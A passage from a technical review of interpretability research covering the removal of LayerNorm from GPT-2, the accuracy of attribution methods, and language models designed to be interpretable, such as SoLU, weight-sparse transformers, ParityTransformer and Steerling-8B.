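Baroni and colleagues compared each model without LayerNorm with two baselines, the original GPT-2 and a copy they fine-tuned for the same number of steps with LayerNorm in place. The table shows the loss without LayerNorm and, in brackets, the gap to the better baseline. The filtered Pile leaves out every sequence with a token that doesn't occur in OpenWebText.

| Model | OpenWebText | Filtered Pile |
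|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.080 (+0.067) | 2.876 (+0.086) |
| Medium | 2.764 (+0.025) | 2.635 (+0.096) |
| Large | 2.638 (+0.014) | 2.516 (+0.081) |
| XL | 2.505 (+0.025) | 2.399 (+0.025) |

On the filtered Pile, the original models always performed better than the fine-tuned copies, so part of the gap between the originals and the models without LayerNorm comes from fine-tuning on OpenWebText. The gap to the fine-tuned copies was about 0.06 for Small and Medium, 0.009 for Large and 0.017 for XL.

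The gap stayed roughly constant with longer fine-tuning, and Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm has a small but lasting benefit. The speed of removal may also affect the gap. Heimersheim's slower schedule for GPT-2 small left a gap of 0.034 on OpenWebText, about half of the 0.067 in the table.

On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had a mean loss of 130. Its median loss was close to the original's (1.09 versus 1.01), and three of 10,000 sequences caused the high mean. In each, the loss first jumped at the character directly after a line break, which was a form feed, a tab or another line break. It then rose into the thousands or even above a million for the tokens that followed. A loss of one million means the correct token's logit was about one million below the highest. A final LayerNorm would prevent this because it fixes the length of the vector before the unembedding.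 Without one, an unfamiliar input can make the vector, and therefore the logits, as large as the weights allow.

The filter therefore removes the text most likely to cause problems. This text isn't rare, since tabs, the most frequent excluded token, are common in program code. On the unfiltered Pile, the gap to the fine-tuned copies also grew with model size, from 0.03 for Small to 0.08 for Medium and 0.13 for Large.

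### Fading out all norms together

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, avoided these extreme losses with a different method. They fade out all norms at the same time by mixing each LayerNorm with a linear function:

$$\beta+g\,\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+(1-g)\,c\,\tilde\gamma\odot(x-\mu).$$

The weight g is the same for all norms and falls smoothly from 1 to 0, which takes 650 steps in GPT-2 XL. Before the fading starts, the constant c is chosen so that the two functions agree as closely as possible. The learned gain $\tilde\gamma$ starts as a copy of γ. The table compares versions of GPT-2 XL.

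| GPT-2 XL | OpenWebText | Full Pile | Filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 2.480 | 2.467 | 2.382 |
| Norms replaced one at a time | 2.505 | 130.2 | 2.399 |
| Norms faded out, final norm kept | 2.514 | 2.530 | 2.384 |
| All norms faded out | 2.531 | 2.650 | 2.400 |

The model without any norms still does clearly worse on the full Pile than the one with LayerNorm, but removing the norms doesn't have to cause the extreme losses.

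Kanavalau and colleagues also explain why the final norm is special. Suppose the first token is correct in the earlier example of three tokens with logits of 4, 2 and 0. If the final vector doubles in length and no norm follows, the logits become 8, 4 and 0, and the first token's probability rises from 87 to 98 percent. Training can therefore lower the loss on tokens the model already gets right by making vectors longer. With a final norm, lengthening the vector doesn't change the logits. In small models that Kanavalau and colleagues trained themselves, logits grew rapidly once the final norm had faded out.

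Baroni and colleagues' auxiliary loss doesn't prevent such growth because it only penalizes differences between tokens. It stays at zero if all tokens have the same standard deviation, however large. Kanavalau and colleagues instead penalize the distance from a fixed target, which they record before the fading begins. This kept the logits of their small models from growing too large.

### Exact direct logit attribution

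Baroni and colleagues also measured how accurate direct logit attribution is with LayerNorm. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, they compared the estimate from the frozen divisor with the head's true direct effect on the correct token's logit. They computed the true effect by subtracting the head's output from the final vector and normalizing again. On 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average error was 49 percent of the average size of the true effect (95 percent confidence interval: 30 to 66 percent). The error was 58 percent in the fine-tuned copy with LayerNorm and zero in the model without it.

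The zero is guaranteed because, without a final norm, each logit is an exact sum of contributions. The result for the original model is more informative because it shows that freezing the divisor can give a poor estimate of a typical head's effect.

An error of 49 percent can arise even though a single head usually supplies little of the final vector's length, because a small change in the divisor rescales the whole logit, as with self-repair. A 1 percent change moves a logit of 15 by 0.15, which is half of a direct effect of 0.3. The same change would move the difference between logits of 15 and 13 by only 0.02. Direct logit attribution should therefore be more accurate in studies that compare two possible answers, such as "Mary" and "John", but Baroni and colleagues measured only single logits.

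### No improvement for attribution patching

Attribution patching is a fast approximation of activation patching, which tests whether an activation matters by moving it from one prompt to another. A researcher runs the model on a "corrupted" prompt, replaces one activation with its value from a "clean" prompt, and measures how much the output f changes. This takes a separate run for each activation. Attribution patching estimates all the changes from two forward passes and one backward pass:

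$$\Delta\approx\nabla_a f(x_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corrupted}}).$$

The gradient-based estimate of a patch's effect is accurate only if the output changes almost linearly between the corrupted and clean activations. Researchers had suspected LayerNorm of causing much of the error, and a simple example shows why. Let the output be the first entry of a vector after division by the vector's length. If the corrupted vector is (1, 0) and the clean one is (0, 1), patching changes the output from 1 to 0. But the gradient at (1, 0) is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. With a constant divisor of 1, the estimate would correctly be −1.

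Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts like the one about Mary and John, with different names, places and objects. They patched the residual stream of GPT-2 Small before each layer, where attribution patching is known to be inaccurate. Removing LayerNorm made no difference. The average improvement per layer was −0.026 (a slightly larger error), with a standard deviation of 0.082 between layers.

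They conclude that other nonlinear parts of the model, such as the softmax and the feed-forward modules, probably cause most of the error. This is convincing for the residual stream, where a patch replaces everything the model has computed about a token and the change is often large. Patches to single heads or neurons, which the experiment didn't include, are smaller, so LayerNorm could account for more of the error there.

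### Changes inside the model

In GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, attention in layer 3 increases the length of the first token's vector from about 500 to 3,600. Without LayerNorm, the length stays between about 300 and 500 in all layers, similar to that of other tokens. The auxiliary loss encourages this similarity, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without that loss. With a constant divisor, a very long vector would remain too large for the modules that take it as input.

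Removing LayerNorm left attention sinks mostly intact. The sink ratio, again with a threshold of 0.3, fell from 55.3 to 45.3 percent. This agrees with the experiments on Llama-style models, where sinks persisted after changes that greatly reduced massive activations.

Removing LayerNorm stopped entropy neurons, which Baroni and colleagues call confidence neurons, from working. The same three stand out in every version of GPT-2 Medium. In the original model, setting all three to their average activation lowered the entropy of the predictions by more than 3 percent, making the model more confident, but changed the loss by only 0.1 percent. In the model without LayerNorm, doing this had no measurable effect on either. This strongly supports Stolfo and colleagues' explanation that these neurons act by changing the final norm's divisor.

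The models without LayerNorm are also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose to 0.034. For example, a model that is right 57 percent of the time when it is 60 percent confident has a gap of 0.03. Baroni and colleagues print the original model's calibration error as 0.0019, but their confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020, so the correct value is almost certainly 0.019. If so, the error less than doubled. In GPT-2 XL it rose only from 0.022 to 0.025.

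Losing the confidence neurons doesn't fully explain the difference between the models. When the team disabled the top three confidence neurons in the fine-tuned GPT-2 Small with LayerNorm, its entropy matched that of the version without LayerNorm, but its loss was still about 0.06 lower. The growth in vector length that Kanavalau and colleagues describe could also contribute to overconfidence, but they report losses for their GPT-2 models, not calibration.

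### A provable circuit

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) removes LayerNorm to prove statements about part of a model. The model is as large as GPT-2 Small but uses piecewise-linear functions, which proof software can handle more easily, in place of the softmax and the feed-forward nonlinearity. Replacing its 25 LayerNorms over 5,000 training steps raised the loss by only 0.0087.

Without a final norm, the difference between two logits is linear in the final vector. Let $z_y$ and $z_t$ be the logits of the chosen token and its competitor, and $u_y$ and $u_t$ their unembedding vectors. The choice survives any change to the final vector as long as no channel moves by as much as

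$$\rho=\frac{z_y-z_t}{\sum_i|u_{y,i}-u_{t,i}|}.$$

If the chosen token leads by 0.2 and the absolute differences in the denominator add up to 4, every channel can move by up to 0.05. With a normalization layer, the software would also have to track how each change affects the divisor.

Somani applied this to a circuit that decides whether to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark. The proof shows that the circuit chooses the correct mark on each of 1,280 specific prompts, even if every channel of the final vector changes by up to 0.01.

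Removing LayerNorm wasn't enough to make the proof possible, because the products of queries and keys were still too complex. Somani also had to replace the circuit's attention head with a short program that selects tokens by fixed rules, so the proof applies to a rebuilt model. The model before this rebuilding still made the right choice on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts when Somani switched off the two attention heads first chosen for the circuit, so it has another way to solve the task.

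### How far the results reach

Heimersheim argues that if a model can do without LayerNorm, freezing its divisors during analysis probably doesn't hide important behaviour. But the model with constant divisors didn't work at all until fine-tuning changed its weights. The experiments therefore show that a similar model can predict text almost as well without dividing each token by its own standard deviation. The original model may still use this division in places, as it does in its confidence neurons.

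Researchers should also be cautious about using the new models as stand-ins for the originals. The fine-tuning was short, the same confidence neurons stand out, and attribution patching gives very similar results in both. But the new models treat the first token differently, and their calibration has changed. A researcher who finds a circuit in a model without LayerNorm should test it in the original before claiming that GPT-2 uses it.

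Baroni and colleagues have narrowed their claim. In July 2025 they wrote that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". By September, in the workshop version (Baroni, Khara and colleagues, 2025), they claimed only that LayerNorm isn't essential for comparable performance. The ICLR 2026 version is titled *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* and limits the conclusion to "these models".

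The narrower claim fits the evidence better because GPT-2 dates from 2019, and newer language models have different components and far more extreme activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's vector reaches about 310 times the normal length, compared with almost ten times in GPT-2 Medium, so a constant divisor would be a much worse fit at the start of fine-tuning.

According to the LessWrong post, the team tried to remove LayerNorm from Pythia but didn't have time to finish. Baroni and colleagues ask in their ICLR slides whether removal works beyond GPT-2 XL "(and Pythia)", which suggests later progress on Pythia, but the conference abstract includes results only for GPT-2.

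Kanavalau and colleagues tested a more modern design with RMSNorm, rotary position embeddings and SwiGLU. They trained models of this design from scratch on simple children's stories and gradually removed the norms during training. Without any norms, the final loss was 0.8 to 1.8 percent higher than with RMSNorm. The largest model had only 30 million parameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method works with the massive activations of large Llama models.

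## Language models built to be easier to interpret

Freezing or removing norms makes it easier to add up the contributions of a model's parts, but the parts can still be uninterpretable. Several teams have therefore trained models whose neurons, circuits or concepts should be easier to understand. All the language models described below keep some form of normalization. Most of their gains in interpretability come from sparsity or from limits on how information flows, but the earliest design needed an extra LayerNorm to perform well.

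### Softmax linear units

Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One possible reason is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over a combination of neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage this at Anthropic with a new activation function for the feed-forward module:

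$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)=x\odot\mathrm{softmax}(x).$$

The softmax linear unit (SoLU) multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax across the layer, so the neurons suppress one another. An input of (4, 0, 0, 0) barely changes, becoming (3.79, 0, 0, 0), but (1, 1, −1, −1), a feature spread over four neurons, shrinks to (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06). This should push training toward giving important features their own neurons.

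With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary ones that were 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding a LayerNorm between SoLU and the module's second matrix made models of every size up to 50 billion parameters perform like ordinary ones with 0.95 to 1.05 times as many parameters.

However, with gains of one and biases of zero, this LayerNorm restores the shrunken vector to exactly (1, 1, −1, −1). Elhage and colleagues suspect this partly explains the recovery. Spread-out features can pass through as small activations, which researchers easily overlook because they study the neurons before the norm. The norm also cancels the softmax's denominator, so later layers receive the same input as they would with the simpler function $x\odot e^{x}$.

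To measure how readable neurons were, members of the team looked at text on which a neuron fired strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They had one to two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they succeeded for about 60 percent of SoLU neurons and 35 percent of ordinary ones. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 42 and 33 percent.

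The team also trained a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU. Its score was about halfway between those of the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so the norm alone may provide part of the benefit. But they examined only 60 neurons per model, so a difference of about 12 points could be due to chance.

Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about this test because it covers only strong activations. This is a particular problem for SoLU because the added norm can make weak activations matter. The norm also divides all neuron activations in a layer by the same value, like the divisor that attention heads share in Peri-LN.

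### Reading small models from their weights

Researchers can sometimes analyze very small models without examining their activations. Elhage and colleagues' group had earlier reverse-engineered attention-only models with one or two layers by rewriting them in terms of their weights. This approach doesn't work for models with ordinary feed-forward modules, because those modules contain a nonlinear function.

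In a one-layer model, researchers can still see which tokens a neuron makes more likely by multiplying its output weights by the unembedding. One neuron in a one-layer SoLU model fired on base64 text, which looks like random letters and digits, and its weights favoured tokens with random mixed-case letters. If the model has norms, this product gives the relative sizes of a neuron's effects on different tokens, but the absolute sizes also depend on the numbers the norms divide by.

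A bilinear layer also makes the input side readable. It resembles SwiGLU without the SiLU function:

$$G(x)=W_{\text{out}}\big((Wx)\odot(Vx)\big).$$

For any output direction $u$, such as one that favours a particular token, $u\cdot G(x)$ equals $x^{\top}B_u\,x$, where the symmetric matrix $B_u$ depends only on the weights. The eigenvectors of $B_u$ are the input directions that raise or lower this output. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used the same kind of matrix to explain spikes in Llama, but only as an approximation.

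Suppose a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). Its output is $(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2)=x_1^2-x_2^2$, so the first channel raises it and the second lowers it. For the input (3, 1), the output is 9 − 1 = 8. An RMSNorm before the layer would divide both terms by the input's mean square, which is 5, giving 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. The norm therefore changes the size of the output but not the relative contributions of the eigenvectors, which here are the two channels.

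Without norms, a one-layer model with bilinear feed-forward modules and no attention would be an exact quadratic function of its embeddings, so it could be analyzed exactly from its weights alone. This becomes impractical in deep models because the number of possible terms grows quickly with each layer. With 512 channels, one bilinear layer can use about 131,000 different products of two channels, while two layers can use about 2.9 billion products of four. Attention adds another nonlinearity through the softmax.

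### Weight-sparse transformers

Another way to make weights readable is to set most of them to zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They also let only about a quarter of the activations be nonzero at each point where a module reads, computes or writes.

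They replaced GPT-2's LayerNorm with RMSNorm. Mack, Tou and colleagues did the same in a later model "to privilege the origin" (*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, 2026). In a sparse model, zero should mean that a channel carries no information. RMSNorm turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into (2, 0, 0, 0), but LayerNorm turns it into (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58), which makes every channel active.

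RMSNorm also suits sparse weights because folding in its gain only multiplies existing weights, so zeros stay zero. Folding in LayerNorm's mean subtraction would make those zeros nonzero. In the earlier example, it changed the weights (2, 0, 0, 1) to (1.25, −0.75, −0.75, 0.25), doubling the number of connections.

To measure how easy the models were to interpret, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well while holding everything outside the circuit at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task. This comparison measures the benefit of sparse weights, not of RMSNorm.

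One circuit determines whether to close a Python string with a single or double quotation mark, using 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early feed-forward module has one neuron that detects opening quotation marks and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine in this circuit.

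Another circuit uses an attention sink as a threshold to decide whether a list needs one or two closing brackets. One head estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. A second head compares this estimate with a sink. In a simplified case with one ordinary key and a sink whose logit is 6, the key receives 2 percent of the attention if its logit is 2, and 98 percent if its logit is 10. The second head therefore outputs almost nothing in flat lists and switches on in nested ones. This agrees with evidence from gated attention that sinks let heads switch off for particular inputs. The model that closes strings has no sinks, so its circuit works without this mechanism.

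Gao and colleagues used their understanding of the bracket circuit to predict a failure. Averaging over a longer text dilutes the signal, so they expected the model to miss the second bracket in long lists, and it did. Long lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), extends the analysis to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70m.

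The main drawback of weight-sparse models is the compute needed to train them, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000 times that of dense models, according to Mack and colleagues. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both its loss and its circuits. But Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

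### Allowing only a few neurons to fire

Training a model with sparse activations takes less compute than training one with sparse weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model with RMSNorm on simple children's stories. In each feed-forward module, only the eight most active of the 8,192 neurons can fire for a given token.

To score a neuron, one language model call describes the text that activates it, and another uses the description to predict whether the neuron fires on new examples. Guessing would score 0.5.

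| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, small | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, eight neurons active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

All four models have the same norms, so normalization can't explain the differences. Width helps a little, but sparsity accounts for most of the gain. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model with the same loss.

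The circuits were also small. For 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to keep at least 95 percent of the predicted token's probability, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

This design also makes the input norm easier to handle. The module's formula has no bias, so dividing its whole input by a positive number changes how strongly the neurons fire but not which eight are the most active.

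Because this model's neurons are already readable, Korznikov and colleagues used them to check other methods. They trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one feed-forward module and compared the directions each found with the neurons' actual output directions. Neither method recovered the neurons exactly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder.

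### The ParityTransformer

Mack and colleagues brought sparse features to larger models, with 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Before each feed-forward module, their ParityTransformer rewrites the input as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed dictionary. Researchers can study these directions as features, like those of a sparse autoencoder. The module receives only their sum, so any feature it uses must be included there, whereas an autoencoder trained afterwards may find features that the model doesn't use.

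Storing a large dictionary for every layer would take a lot of memory, so the model computes most directions from the feature's number. Each channel uses certain binary digits of that number, and its sign is positive if an even number of them are ones and negative otherwise. For example, feature 5 is 101 in binary, so a channel that uses the first and last digits has a positive sign because both are ones. Mack and colleagues choose the digits so that any two directions are nearly perpendicular.

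Mack and colleagues rescale the bottleneck's output to the length of its input to stabilize training, which brings back a scale factor that depends on all active features. They don't test how this rescaling affects interpretability. The dense models they compare with have the same RMSNorm, so the main comparison shows the effect of the whole bottleneck, including the rescaling.

The ParityTransformer had mixed results on a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders. A few of its features could identify labelled concepts slightly better than a few features from either of two autoencoders (0.802 against 0.786 and 0.769). But automatically generated descriptions fit its features less well (0.796 against 0.859 and 0.891). In three known circuits, researchers could change the model's answer by editing fewer features than they needed to edit with autoencoders. This advantage was smallest in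 the circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John. That circuit relies mainly on attention, where the model has no bottleneck.

The 1.3-billion-parameter ParityTransformer needed 20 billion tokens to reach about the same loss as a dense model trained on 3 billion. Each token also took longer to process. Overall, Mack and colleagues estimate that training takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as for a dense model at this size, far less than the estimate for weight-sparse models. They haven't tested whether the ratio stays the same in larger models.

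### The Dual-Stream Transformer

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) separates information by its source. Attention writes to one residual stream and feed-forward modules to another, and most modules read the sum of the two. The design also divides the channels into blocks, one for each attention head, and restricts how heads exchange information.

An ordinary LayerNorm would undermine this separation because a large value in one block would shrink all the others. Kerce and Fox therefore normalize each block on its own:

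$$\mathrm{CLN}(x)_h=\gamma_h\odot\frac{x_h-\mu_h}{\sigma_h}+\beta_h ,$$

where $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are the mean and standard deviation of block h. In a model with six heads, a researcher has to freeze six divisors per token instead of one, but each affects only a sixth of the channels. The norm also removes differences in size between blocks, so before the gain a block with very little activity becomes as large as any other. Queries and keys still combine all blocks, so attention patterns don't separate by head.

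In the recommended version, attention heads exchange information only through single numbers, which form a 6 × 6 table that researchers can inspect. Kerce and Fox trained their models, which have about 29 million parameters, on teaching materials for schoolchildren.

| How heads exchange information | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Without restrictions | 2.42 | – |
| One number per pair of heads | 2.48 | 2.5% |
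| Not in attention, freely in feed-forward modules | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Not at all | 2.62 | about 8% |

These percentages leave out the effect of splitting the stream, because the unrestricted model in the first row already has two streams. In a separate experiment, the split raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, about 3.5 percent. If the increases are additive, the recommended version's loss is about 6 percent higher than that of a model with a single stream.

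The restrictions made heads more specialized. When heads couldn't exchange information in attention, the best head attended most strongly to a pronoun's antecedent in 48.3 percent of cases, compared with 25 to 30 percent for heads in the unrestricted model. Kerce and Fox varied the streams and the exchange between heads but not the normalization, so their experiments can't show how much normalizing each block separately contributes.

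### Steerling-8B and its concept module

Steerling-8B is the largest of these 2026 models. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues trained it at Guide Labs on 1.35 trillion tokens (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). It is a diffusion language model that fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always predicting the next token.

Just before the unembedding, a concept module splits the final vector h into three parts:

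$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon,\qquad \mathrm{logit}_y=\hat k\cdot w_y+\hat u\cdot w_y+\varepsilon\cdot w_y .$$

The first part is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 named concepts, which the model learned from automatically labelled text. The second is a similar sum for about 101,000 unnamed concepts, and ε is the remainder. No norm comes between these parts and the logits, so each concept's direct contribution to the logits can be calculated exactly. In GPT-2 models fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, this is true of contributions from every layer. In Steerling-8B it is true only of the last step, and tracing a concept back to earlier layers still means going through norms.

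The sum would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless, because ε always makes up the difference. A more useful measure is the share of the logit that comes from concepts, taken as a fraction of the sum of the three terms' absolute values. Madsen and colleagues report 87.6 percent, but this includes unnamed concepts.

The rest of the model uses RMSNorm and QK-norm. Madsen and colleagues describe the placement only as "post-norm", which is ambiguous. Every model in their scaling experiments has the same norms, so the experiments don't test whether normalization affects how well the concepts work.

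Researchers can also change the output by adding a concept's direction to the model's internal vectors. This method scored 1.15 out of 2 on a test that combines how strongly a concept appears with how fluent the text is. Naming the concept in the prompt scored 1.16, but with an earlier version of the model. The concept module gives a more precise account of the output than a prompt does, but not clearly better control over it.

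### Does interpretability have to cost capability?

Many researchers think that forcing a model to use parts humans can understand makes it less capable. Madsen and colleagues cite earlier work expressing this concern, and the lower performance of the Dual-Stream Transformer, the ParityTransformer and weight-sparse models supports it. Elhage and colleagues explained that even a small loss in performance matters because a company that spends millions of dollars on training would have to spend millions more to get an equally good model that is easier to interpret.

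Madsen and colleagues reply that the penalty doesn't grow with scale. Their concept module makes up 89 percent of the parameters in their smallest model but only 4 percent in Steerling-8B. They also trained models of many sizes with and without the module and concluded that it shifts the curve of loss against compute by a small, fixed amount. The next table compares Steerling-8B with other models, using average scores on seven benchmarks before instruction tuning and six afterwards.

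| Model | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B is ahead of LLaMA2 but well behind the three strongest models, especially after instruction tuning. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute and different data, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from the concept module. LLaDA is also a diffusion model, so the difference between diffusion and next-token prediction doesn't explain its lead over Steerling-8B.

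An experiment by Madsen and colleagues suggests that stricter interpretability would reduce performance. They removed ε from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, so all of its output had to pass through concepts. Its loss was clearly higher throughout training, and its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, was about 31 percent instead of 36. They therefore kept ε in Steerling-8B, whose performance drop is small partly because it can bypass its concepts.

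The evidence for a fixed penalty also comes from much smaller training runs. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest runs in the scaling experiments, and its loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted from those experiments. Measuring the penalty at this size would require training an otherwise identical model without the concept module on the same data.
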